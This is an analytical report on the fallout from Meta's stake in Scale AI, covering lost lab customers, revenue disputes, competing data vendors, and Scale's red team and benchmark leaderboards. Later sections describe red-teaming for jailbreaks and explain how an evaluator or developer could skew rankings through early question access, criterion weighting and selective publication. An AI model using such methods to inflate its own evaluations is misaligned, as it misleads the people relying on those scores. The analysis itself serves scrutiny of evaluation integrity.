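Google was Scale's largest customer, and its exit is the best known. Five people familiar with the matter said Google planned to cut ties with Scale, according to a Reuters report that Ada Derana carried on June 14. Google had already talked to several of Scale's competitors that week about taking over the work. One of the five said Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Google spent about $150 million in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue that year.

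Google declined to comment to Reuters and did not immediately respond to Fortune, and Scale would not discuss the account. In November, CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) described Google's work as paused, citing other media reports, and Google again did not respond. The exit that matters most to this case therefore rests on anonymous sources, although there were five of them and Google did not deny it to any of the three outlets.

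Three of the sources also said that Google had been trying for over a year to spread its data work over more suppliers. Even so, Google had planned to spend a third more with Scale in 2025 than in 2024. Both can be true if Google's total spending on data was growing fast enough for Scale to earn more from a smaller share. Diversification would then have slowed the growth of Scale's business with Google without ending it. After the Meta deal, according to the sources, Google wanted to move off Scale on all its key contracts.

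It could do so quickly, two sources said, because of the way data-labeling contracts are structured.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the four to have confirmed its exit, and it appeared to change its mind within three days. On June 16, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as not wanting to "ice the ecosystem" because a supplier had been acquired. On June 19, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the company was phasing out its work with Scale.

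The dates make the reversal look more sudden than it was. Friar made the remarks at a conference in Paris the week before, and the Reuters report of June 14 already mentioned them. The same report cited other sources who said OpenAI had decided several months earlier to pull back from Scale. Friar may have been describing OpenAI's general attitude to suppliers, or trying to stay on good terms with one of them. Friar also said that OpenAI bought from many vendors and that smarter models needed "real expertise", which is close to the reason OpenAI gave a few days later.

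The spokesperson told Metz that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI was already winding down the work before Meta bought its stake. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, because it was now building models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI was relying more on other vendors, including Mercor.

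This explanation suits OpenAI, which did not want to say publicly that a competitor might have seen its plans. It is still fairly credible, because Reuters and Forbes had reported the earlier pullback before the spokesperson confirmed anything. The deal probably did not start the pullback, but it may have turned a gradual reduction into a complete exit.

Scale's public position in November is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Cinelli told CNBC that Scale was "still in business with all our customers" and worked with all the major AI labs, but would not discuss particular ones. OpenAI's last projects may still have been running, or Cinelli may not have been counting former customers. Scale's website at the time listed Meta as a client but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

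### Microsoft and xAI

The evidence on Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is thin. Reuters reported that Microsoft was "backing away" but did not say how many sources supported this or how much work was involved. Microsoft declined to comment. A single source said xAI was looking to exit. By November CNBC could cite several media reports that xAI had paused its work with Scale, but xAI did not respond to Reuters or CNBC. The reported pause may not be permanent, and there are no public figures for what either company spent.

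### What happened to Scale's revenue

Scale told Forbes that its revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024. Revenue therefore grew by up to 15% in a year when its largest customer reportedly left. However, Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* gives a much higher figure for 2024, and the AI search company Komo reports that revenue more than doubled in 2025. Scale's review of the year, Scale AI (2026), reports more than $1 billion in "new business", which is easy to confuse with revenue.

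| Period | Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $870 million | Sources quoted by Reuters; Scale, to Forbes | Revenue |
| 2024 | Close to $1 billion | Scale spokesperson, to CNBC | Revenue |
| End of 2024 | $1.5 billion | Sacra | Estimated annualized revenue |
| 2025 | Just under $1 billion | Scale, to Forbes | Revenue |
| 2025 | More than $1 billion | Scale AI | New business |
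| 2025 | About $2 billion | Komo | Revenue |

Komo's figure of $2 billion for Scale's 2025 revenue is almost certainly wrong. Together with the $870 million from 2024, it would exceed the $2.5 billion that, according to Forbes, Scale had brought in over its entire history by May 2026. Komo attributes the growth to the $1 billion of new bookings, and may have added them to the 2024 revenue.

Sacra's estimate instead takes the pace of sales at the end of the year and projects it over twelve months. For a growing company, this is higher than the year's actual revenue. Even so, the gap is hard to explain. If sales rose steadily through 2024 to an annual pace of $1.5 billion and totaled $870 million for the year, the annual pace in January must have been only about $240 million, and Scale would have grown sixfold in twelve months.

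The smaller disagreement, over revenue in 2024, matters more. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC in August 2025 that the figure was close to $1 billion. If that is more accurate than $870 million, Scale hardly grew in 2025. All of these company figures are unaudited and come from a private business that wanted to reassure people.

Annual totals also don't show when revenue came in, and Scale had its old customers for more than five months of 2025. If Google had been spending its $200 million evenly over the year and stopped in the middle of June, Scale would have lost about $110 million in the remaining months. That is more than a tenth of its revenue, and Scale would have had to replace it to keep revenue level. Cinelli said in November that the data business had grown every month since the deal. This could be true even after a large loss, because customers were already leaving in the month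 from which he measured growth. Some of the replacement revenue may have come from Meta, which had said it would deepen its data work with Scale.

### Layoffs and the turn to other customers

In July 2025, a month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its workforce, and ended work with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, Droege admitted that the company had expanded its generative AI operation too quickly and set a goal of winning back customers that had slowed their work with Scale. That goal contradicts Cinelli's later claim, because it implies that some customers had not stayed.

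Scale had started shifting to a different kind of customer before Meta's investment. It had a business building custom AI applications for companies and governments, and Droege promised in his June letter to "double down" on it. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that in September he told an audience in Washington that Scale was moving beyond labeling, with a focus on government. The US Defense Department signed contracts with Scale for $99 million in August and $100 million in September. Forbes reported that Droege's first priority as chief executive was to move investment from data labeling to applications, for customers such as Ernst & Young, Cisco and the US military.

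Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over from Droege as permanent chief executive on August 10, 2026. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that Scale's applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. The data business was therefore still the larger of the two more than a year after the customers left, so Scale had kept or replaced a good deal of its old work.

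Scale then cut that side of the company again. Business Insider reported on December 3, 2026 that Scale had laid off people from its frontier data team, which refines and evaluates models for AI labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, puts the number at dozens, citing a person familiar with the matter. The headline of a South Korean report, 유진 (2026), *알렉산드르 왕 메타행 이후 계속되는 후폭풍…스케일AI, SW 엔지니어 추가 감원*, indicates that software engineers were among them. Scale confirmed the restructuring and said it was still investing in the business. It had about 1,300 staff in mid-2026, roughly as many as after the July 2025 cuts, so hiring had kept pace with departures until then.

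Faisal describes the frontier data team as serving labs "including OpenAI and Google", but does not report that either had resumed work with Scale, and the phrase may only refer to the team's former clients. Two days before the Business Insider story, Estrada listed Scale's customers as EY (Ernst & Young), the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name). Meta is the only AI lab on that list. DeSouza told Estrada that Scale was deepening its work with leading labs, but did not name any.

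### Why the customers left

Five people told Reuters that customers were leaving because they feared leaks. Droege gave Forbes a similar explanation a year later, saying the company had expected turbulence because "our founder went to another lab to help them".

The pattern of departures fits this explanation. The sources expected carmakers and the US government to stay with Scale, and the Defense Department later signed two large contracts. These customers had little reason to hide their plans from Meta. If poor work had driven the labs away, these customers might have left too. The comparison is imperfect, because carmakers and armies buy different services than labs do and may be less demanding.

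Scale has since described the same risk that worried these customers. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), the company explains why it refuses to sell data to Chinese labs. Fenkell writes that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and shows where American AI is heading. Fenkell's concern is China, but if the data reveals that much to a Chinese competitor, it would reveal as much to Meta, so Scale's defense has to be that Meta never sees it.

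Demand for specialists could also explain why customers left Scale, and it explains OpenAI's departure better than Meta's purchase does. Scale made its name with large numbers of contractors who labeled text and images. It later recruited people with doctorates and nursing degrees, but OpenAI evidently thought other vendors did this better. Demand for specialists explains Google's behavior less well. A lab that needs rarer experts can add vendors who have them, as Google had been doing, and keep its routine work with its existing supplier. It has no obvious reason to abandon every key contract in the week that a competitor buys into that supplier.

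Complaints about quality are hard to separate from concerns about Meta's purchase. OpenAI's statement came closest to such a complaint, but it described a lack of expertise rather than careless or mistaken labels. Google's plan to raise its spending by a third suggests it wasn't seriously dissatisfied, though a customer can be unhappy with a supplier and still need its capacity.

Over-hiring can't explain why the customers left, and it is at best a partial explanation of the layoffs. A vendor that has hired enough people to serve a $200 million customer has too many once that customer leaves. Droege could be right that Scale had grown too fast, and the customers' exits could still have made the cuts necessary.

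Google probably moved away from Scale both because it feared leaks and because it had already diversified. It had spent a year getting to know other vendors, and its contracts were easy to end, so switching was easy enough that even a small risk of a leak could justify it. A lab that depended on Scale alone might have stayed despite the same fear.

On this evidence, the deal was the main cause of Google's exit and at most hastened OpenAI's. The reports on Microsoft and xAI give too little detail to judge the deal's effect on them. Reuters's sources said that OpenAI spent far less with Scale than Google did, so most of the business Scale lost from these two was probably lost because of the deal.

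Meta seems to have expected this. Newcomer reports that Meta argued its own sales force could more than make up for the lost labs by selling Scale's services to other companies, and that some investors were not convinced. The exits were also unlikely to deter Meta, given the sums involved. At the 50% margin assumed earlier, even losing Google would cost a 49% owner $49 million a year, about a third of one percent of the price Meta had just paid.

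## Where the displaced work went and what Meta gained

The labs that left Scale AI seem to have found other suppliers quickly. By July 2026, Mercor was telling potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, The Information reported. The labs also had a large alternative in Surge AI, which was already bigger than Scale. Surge's 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion, according to a Forbes figure that Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) repeats, while Scale has put its own at between $870 million and $1 billion. A 2026 encyclopedia entry, *Surge AI*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as customers, though given its date, some may have joined after leaving Scale.

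### How fast other vendors grew

Scale's competitors described a rush of business within days of the deal. *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes Garrett Lord, chief executive of the vendor Handshake, as saying demand had "tripled overnight". Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, said the company had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks. *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Mercor's Brendan Foody spoke of "a huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale.

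All three were competing for those customers, and a Scale spokesperson complained to TIME that smaller competitors were spreading false claims. Potential contracts are also not yet revenue. Handshake's AI training business was bringing in only $5 million to $10 million a year around that time, two people familiar with its finances told The Information. Tripling that would have added at most $20 million, a tenth of what Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025.

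The later revenue figures are more useful, but they don't all measure the same thing. Annualized revenue is typically the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, as The Information explains, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past year. Gross revenue includes the money a vendor passes on to its experts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor's figures are gross, and that Mercor makes its money by charging a percentage fee. The latest figures are estimates from Sacra's profile *Mercor*.

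| Vendor | Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 2024 | About $1.2 billion | Revenue for the year | Huxiu, citing Forbes |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million | Annualized gross revenue | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | September 2025 | Over $450 million | Annualized gross revenue | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Gross revenue for the year, worked out from 2026 growth | The Information |
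| Mercor | End of 2025 | $760 million | Annualized gross revenue | Sacra |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue for six months | The Information |
| Mercor | End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Annualized gross revenue | Sacra |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Annualized gross revenue from AI training | The Information |
| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Annualized gross revenue from AI training | The Information |

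The Mercor figures for 2025 are reasonably consistent. If sales rose linearly from each annualized figure to the next, starting from Sacra's $35 million at the end of 2024, Mercor would have taken in about $330 million over the year, close to the $360 million in the table.

Payments to contractors give a rough idea of how much Mercor keeps. The company says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story from August. Sacra's estimates suggest that annualized gross revenue was then between $2 billion and $2.3 billion. Mercor would therefore keep roughly 27% to 37% of what customers pay, before paying its own staff and other costs. For the first half of 2026, that share comes to about $165 million to $230 million.

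If Scale's margin was similar, losing Google cost a 49% owner between about $26 million and $36 million a year, less than the $49 million calculated earlier with an assumed margin of 50%. A correspondingly smaller gain would then be enough to make refusing to serve a rival profitable.

Public information on several other vendors covers funding rather than revenue. Labelbox (2026) announced in October that it had raised more than $100 million. Investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion by September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. Investors evidently expect the market to have room for more vendors. If they are right, it would be harder for any lab to gain much by buying one.

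### How much of the growth came from Scale's customers

Mercor's growth in the summer of 2025 probably owed a lot to customers leaving Scale. 20VC's podcast page *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025) puts Mercor's revenue in mid-September at $500 million, four times its level at the time of Meta's deal with Scale. If so, Mercor's revenue was running at about $125 million a year in June, up only $25 million since March, and it grew by $375 million in the next three months.

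These are promotional figures, and the page rounds up from the "over $450 million" reported elsewhere that month. But even if they are right, the exits from Scale don't explain all of the increase. If Mercor had taken over all the spending Google planned with Scale in 2025, that would account for $200 million of the $375 million increase. OpenAI's spending was much smaller and already falling before the deal.

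Growth since then has mostly come from rising demand. Between September 2025 and October 2026, Mercor's annualized revenue rose by about $2.5 billion, more than 12 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale, so displaced work could not have supplied that much.

Demand was also growing quickly before Meta made its offer. Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, according to Weinberg's *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*. Mercor went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue in 11 months, and none of that growth came from the exits. In January 2025, Palazzolo's *A Competitor of Scale AI Doubles Its Revenue, Thanks to Reasoning* attributed another vendor's growth to models that reason through a problem before answering. Labs train these models on step-by-step solutions, which experts have to write.

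The exits affected which vendors received the new spending. Scale's revenue grew by at most 15% in 2025 while Mercor's multiplied, and Scale would probably have gained more from the boom if Google had stayed. The blogger Selina writes in *Mercor* that the Meta deal pushed more work to vendors such as Mercor, but that labs did not regard Scale as a leader in highly skilled work. If so, Scale would have missed part of the boom even without the deal.

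Revenue totals can't show whether the labs that left got worse terms. Allain and colleagues' theory predicts that the remaining independent vendors will charge more once a rival lab owns one of their competitors. Higher prices would raise those vendors' revenue, but so would more work. Mercor's revenue also rises when experts' pay does, because it charges a percentage fee. A proper test would compare hourly rates, delivery times and the share of rejected work before and after June 2025, but labs have little reason to publish these figures.

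### What made switching possible

Labs could move their work partly because most raters are gig workers who are not tied to a vendor. Most probably work part-time. Mercor pays an average of about $133 per contractor per day, which would be less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. It pays 30,000 contractors each day, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million experts that Riley reports in Mercor's network. Raters can probably sign up with several vendors, so some may be able to follow when a lab moves a project.

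Jobs are also short, so a lab can often let one finish and give the next to another supplier. Lambert's example of a small contract lasted six weeks. Some of Scale's own employees were also available to rival data firms, and Perrigo reported that several had signed contracts with two of these firms within a week of the deal.

Google had already left a major vendor, Appen, even though no lab had bought a stake in it. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue until early 2024, when it took its business elsewhere, according to Selina. Appen's market value, once about $4.5 billion, was about $140 million when Selina wrote. Selina also says AI models can increasingly do Appen's kind of work faster and more cheaply, so a lab that leaves a vendor of general raters may not need to find other people.

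Labs can also recruit experts themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms, Siriser and Xpert, that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Chinese labs build their own data and environments for reinforcement learning because the data they could buy was relatively poor, according to a blog's summary of Lambert's observations in China (bayesiansapien, 2026).

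Huxiu's account of the Chinese market makes that complaint plausible. In one example, an order worth 5 million yuan passed through several layers of subcontractors, and only 5% of the result was careful labeling, with the rest padding. Large buyers have responded by training a model with and without each vendor's data to see whether it helps, and permanently banning vendors whose data does not. A lab that tests this way can find out fairly soon whether a replacement vendor is any good. It could also catch a vendor's owner deliberately giving it bad data, if the damage were large enough to show up in the finished model.

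Writers disagree about how much labs need vendors. Palazzolo calls them important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have occasionally cut spending and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls the companies that supply expert data a "core determinant" of progress in AI. Both may be right, because a lab can postpone an order for a few months even if it could not go years without expert data.

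### Chinese labs as customers

American vendors also sell to Chinese labs, which suggests that independent vendors will sell to almost anyone who pays. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is second-hand, though it comes from people in a position to know. It averages about $83 million per lab, while Lord told Perrigo in 2025 that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data.

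Sales by individual vendors make the estimate more plausible but don't confirm it. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Mercor got about 2% of its revenue, or at most about $12 million, from Chinese labs in the second quarter of 2026. The publication ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to such work, including Surge, Turing and Invisible, though EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company.

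Huxiu puts China's budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. Forbes's sources put Chinese spending on American vendors alone at $500 million. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Huxiu counted only domestic purchases or Forbes's sources included simpler labeling.

Even if the true figure is half as large, the trade shows how willing independent vendors are to take on customers. Osawa reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, despite political pressure at home. Vendors also offer some standardized datasets to several buyers, so a lab can buy part of what it needs ready-made. American labs leaving Scale were much less controversial customers than these buyers, and often larger. The comparison is less informative about a vendor that a lab owns, since independent vendors don't profit when one of their customers falls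 behind.

The US government could close this market more effectively than any lab. Representative Michael McCaul warned vendors to stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that officials can stop the sales under existing law.

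In December 2026 the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, joined the criticism of Mercor, attacking it for selling to Chinese customers, and Foody denied that Mercor was helping those customers copy American models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Scale refuses such sales, so it would lose nothing if the government banned them.

### What would be harder to replace

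Specialists are the clearest exception to easy switching. Siddharth told Perrigo that for some subjects one expert is no longer enough to improve a model, and a lab needs a team. Vendors have begun to employ these experts permanently. Handshake has about 800 working full-time, according to Huxiu. An expert with a full-time job at one vendor can't easily follow a lab's project to another. As such jobs become more common, a vendor's owner would have more power to keep experts away from its rivals.

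Expert-written tasks can substantially improve a model. Mercor reported that it trained a version of the open Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from about 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes. Mercor was advertising its own product, but the result suggests what a lab might lose without access to a good team.

The people who organize the work are also scarce. Surge had about 110 employees in 2025, and its 2024 revenue was more than $10 million for each of them. In February 2026, Mercor offered employees of Micro1 signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). A vendor would not offer that much if it could train such staff quickly.

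Building RL environments takes longer than setting up a rating project. Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications and was supplying several frontier labs before Mercor bought the company. If a lab had bought it instead, the lab's rivals could have found other programmers but might have waited months for comparable software. Staff with government security clearances would also be hard to replace, because a vendor can't issue clearances itself.

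The exits also concentrated a lot of work in one vendor, Mercor. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models. In *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein treats this as a risk to Mercor, because a large customer might switch to a rival. It is also a risk to the labs, because if one of them bought Mercor, the others might want to move more than $2 billion of work a year at once, which the remaining vendors would find much harder to absorb than Google's $200 million.

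### What Meta got for its money

Meta kept buying from Scale's competitors. It was still working with Mercor in April 2026, ten months after the purchase, when it suspended that work because of a security breach at Mercor, according to TNW's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The encyclopedia entry on Surge also still listed Meta as a customer that year. Meta evidently wanted something that Scale could not provide, or could not provide in sufficient quantity. Customer foreclosure is also an unlikely description of the deal, since Meta's purchases were helping to keep Scale's competitors in business.

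Two months later, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), Meta had drafted its own engineers into a unit of 6,500 people, where some had to label data. Staff called the unit "the gulag", and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious".

This was an expensive way to get labels. Selina puts the top rate that Scale pays its experts at about $150 an hour. If an engineer costs Meta $400,000 a year, a hypothetical but modest figure, each hour of labeling costs $200, not counting the engineering work left undone. Meta may still have had good reasons, since its engineers know its internal code and tools, which outside experts don't, and keeping the work in-house also keeps it secret. But if close cooperation with Scale had been working well, Meta would have had less need to assign engineers who did not want the job.

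The savings on human data were never likely to justify the price of Meta's stake in Scale. Suppose Meta spent $1 billion a year on human data, Lord's estimate for a leading lab, and gave all of it to Scale. With a margin like Mercor's, Scale would keep $270 million to $370 million, and Meta's 49% share of that would be between about $130 million and $180 million a year. At that rate, Meta would need roughly 80 to 110 years to recover $14.3 billion. It could take longer because this calculation ignores Scale's other costs, or less time because Meta also bought a share of what Scale earns from other customers and may be able to sell its stake one day.

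Better coordination with Scale could have been worth more to Meta than saving the markup, but Scale's promises to other customers limited it. If Meta really has neither preferential access nor significant influence, its researchers work with Scale much as any other large customer's would. Meta could get the full benefit of integration only if Scale broke the promises meant to keep the other labs as customers.

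Scale's cuts to its frontier data team in December 2026 also suggest that Meta was not sending it enough of this work to make up for the customers who had left. Meta did hire Wang and some of his colleagues, and there is much stronger public evidence for that benefit than for any saving on data.

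## Scale's red team and benchmarks under a lab's part-ownership

Scale AI also tests models, using a human red team and published rankings. Part-ownership by a lab is more awkward for this work than for labeling, because a red team sees safety faults before they are fixed, and rankings are of little use to readers who suspect that Scale favors its part-owner.

### The red team cuts

Some months after Meta bought its stake, Scale ended the assignments of 12 contractors on its red team. Business Insider first reported the cuts, and TelecomLive's *‘Your assignment is terminated’* summarizes its story. One former member estimated that the team had lost about half its people. Scale said that the 12 were a small fraction of the team and that the cuts were related to performance.

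The two accounts may be counting different groups. If 12 people were half the team, it had about 24 members, but Scale has trained thousands of people for red-teaming. Scale's explanation is also more plausible if the team was large, because several hundred people could easily include 12 weak performers, while it's unlikely that half of a small specialist team would fail at once.

The team's work had reportedly declined after the Meta deal, which fits what is known about its customers. An unsigned wiki article on Scale AI names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers the team worked with, and the departures of OpenAI and Google are the best documented of any Scale customers. Neither would want a company half-owned by Meta to have a list of ways to break its models. A lack of work could explain the cuts even if the contractors had done nothing wrong, though Scale may have chosen to drop the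 people it rated lowest.

The team's former leader, apparently Willow Primack, went to OpenAI. Primack had been a Scale vice president and had run a global team of 150 people. The Org's *Willow Primack* dates the start of Primack's job on OpenAI's research staff to July 2025, the month after the deal.

### Where the skill went

OpenAI does much the same work in-house. Its Human Data team looks for unexpected behavior in OpenAI's models and runs red-teaming campaigns, according to the job advertisement *Research Program Manager*, which offers $239,000 to $328,000 a year. In June 2026, Scale AI's *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* offered $121,600 to $190,000 a year for someone to manage the red team's relations with frontier labs. The jobs differ, but a lab that pays this much more can probably hire any Scale tester it wants.

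The same advertisement shows that Scale was still red-teaming models. The team was testing them for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), misuse of agents, and help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Scale described its partners as "major model developers", but Meta was the only frontier lab among the customers it named. The new manager was to turn "one-off projects" into lasting work, so at least some labs were apparently buying from the team only occasionally.

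At least one experienced manager therefore moved to another lab, and Scale kept some kind of team. No public record shows where the 12 contractors went, but they could have joined other vendors, since most of this work is freelance.

The industry may still lose something when a tester moves in-house. An attack that works on one company's model often works on others. An outside team that tests several models can use what it learns from one to examine the next, while a tester at OpenAI mostly sees OpenAI's models.

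A lab can also take testers away from its rivals by hiring them, without buying their company. In June 2026 Meta hired employees of Virtue AI, a security startup that had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta let them go four months later and that a spokesperson blamed clashing work styles. When it hired them, Meta had owned 49% of Scale, which had its own red team, for a year, so it evidently wanted people or skills that the stake had not given it.

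### Scale's rankings and Humanity's Last Exam

Scale began publishing rankings in May 2024 through its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). Scale called itself a "third-party model evaluator" in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). The first four rankings covered coding, math, following instructions and languages. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, checked its raters' expertise, and planned to have outside organizations review its work. In February 2025 it became an outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute.

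Scale was not fully independent of the labs even then. It sold them training data, and Meta and Amazon had invested in it about a week before the first rankings appeared. That funding round raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $14 billion, so the round's investors together got about 7% of the company. The 2025 purchase greatly increased what had been a small conflict of interest.

Scale has since expanded this work. It introduced 15 new benchmarks in 2025, and at the end of the year *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) announced model awards based entirely on Scale's own rankings. Three months after the Meta deal, Scale also launched SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by popular vote. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the voters are contributors in more than 100 countries who get free use of expensive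 models. They come from Scale's own network, so some may have spent months rating answers for Meta under Meta's guidelines. Those voters could then prefer the style they had learned to reward, without anyone intending it.

Humanity's Last Exam is Scale's best-known benchmark and one of the least exposed to Meta. Scale made it with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) lists both organizations as authors. Nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting more than 70,000 difficult questions, of which about 13,000 were too hard for several leading models. Scale recruited reviewers with graduate degrees through its Outlier platform to help narrow these down, and the final public exam has 2,500 questions.

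The organizers settled on those questions in April 2025, two months before Meta's purchase, so the deal can't have affected the choice. Most questions have one short correct answer, which leaves a grader little discretion. The automatic grader is OpenAI's o3-mini. Outsiders can also run the test themselves, as Artificial Analysis does for its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, so a false score from Scale would probably stand out.

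The private part of the exam is harder to check because Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives no scores on it. The organizers kept back this set of similar questions to find out whether models had merely learned the public ones. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, is among the Scale staff credited with creating the exam. There is no evidence that Wang took any private questions to Meta, but publishing scores on them would help settle whether he did.

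### How an evaluator could tilt the results

An evaluator with a favorite can get the ranking it wants without falsifying a score, through ordinary decisions that are each easy to defend on their own.

| Decision | How it could favor the owner's model | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to include | Choose subjects in which the model is strong | Outsiders approve the tasks before anyone tests a model |
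| Who sees the questions early | Let the owner train on them | Private questions, a log of everyone with access, and a second set kept back |
| Who grades, and by what rules | Reward the model's style | Hidden model names, published rules, and repeat grading by another organization |
| When to publish, and which results | Wait until the model leads, or leave out its failures | Fixed dates and publication of every result |

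Even an honest way of choosing tasks can favor some models. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. A biased evaluator could do this deliberately by filtering questions with only models from its owner's competitors.

Changing the weights of a benchmark's criteria can reverse a ranking even if every grade stays the same. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of the criteria for accuracy and 40% of those for giving proper warnings, while model B satisfies 60% and 80%. A wins by 70% to 65% if accuracy counts three times as much as warnings, but B wins by 70% to 60% if the two count equally. In Scale's Professional Reasoning Benchmark, which tests finance and law, each task has 10 to 30 criteria that Scale weights from −10 to +10. Publishing the weights lets outsiders check whether other reasonable weights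 would change the winner.

Early access to even a few of the questions can raise a model's score enough to change its rank. A model that would normally get half of a test right scores 55% if it has memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions. Scale Labs, the research division that now publishes the rankings, listed its results in October 2026. The gap between first and second place was less than five points in 14 of the 17 rankings that named the leading model.

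To test a model, Scale usually has to send the questions to the developer's own computers, and the developer could save them for training. Scale's main defense is a rule that a model can enter a ranking only the first time its developer encounters the questions. But Scale has allowed exceptions for major launches from the start, promising to mark those entries, and it evidently adds newer models to existing rankings. In October 2026, for example, its ranking for writing software tests included Anthropic's Fable 5.1, marked as new, above two earlier Anthropic models. This weakens the rule for every developer, not only Meta. The rule also doesn't address whether a developer could get questions from someone inside Scale.

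Selective publication has already caused trouble at LMArena, an evaluator that ranks chatbots by users' votes and that Meta did not own. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will typically be about two standard errors too high. A developer that publishes only that score gains an advantage without seeing a question or influencing a grader.

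### Whether Scale has favored Meta

There is no public finding that Scale has tilted a result toward Meta. The October rankings don't show general favoritism either. Of the 17 that named the leading model, Anthropic and Meta each led five, OpenAI led four and Google led three. One of Meta's leads, in a test of software tool use, was within the margin of error.

Meta's models, though, took all three top places in the rankings for finance, law and crisis support. The only other developer to do this was Anthropic, in one ranking. In the crisis-support test, which Scale Labs published on October 9, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B came third, ahead of every other developer's best model. In all three subjects, someone has to decide what a good answer is. No Meta model reached the top three in any of the five coding rankings, where running the code can often show whether an answer is correct.

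Deliberate bias would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Meta may have worked hard on how its models give advice, which matters to a company with billions of users. It also buys training data from Scale. If similar experts write that data and Scale's tests, Meta's models may have learned what those experts like. The results would then exaggerate how useful the models are to anyone else, even if Scale graded every answer fairly.

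Outside testing makes Meta's good results believable but does not confirm them. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked Meta's new model fourth overall in April, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model ranked fourth overall can easily be first in some subjects. Anyone can check the finance and law results more directly, because all 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria are public. A researcher could have a different grader mark the same models and see whether Meta still takes the top three places. However, developers can also train on public tasks.

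Scale could at least disclose Meta's stake in the company next to its results. In October 2026, Scale listed Meta on its main rankings page among the developers whose models it had evaluated, but did not mention the stake there.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

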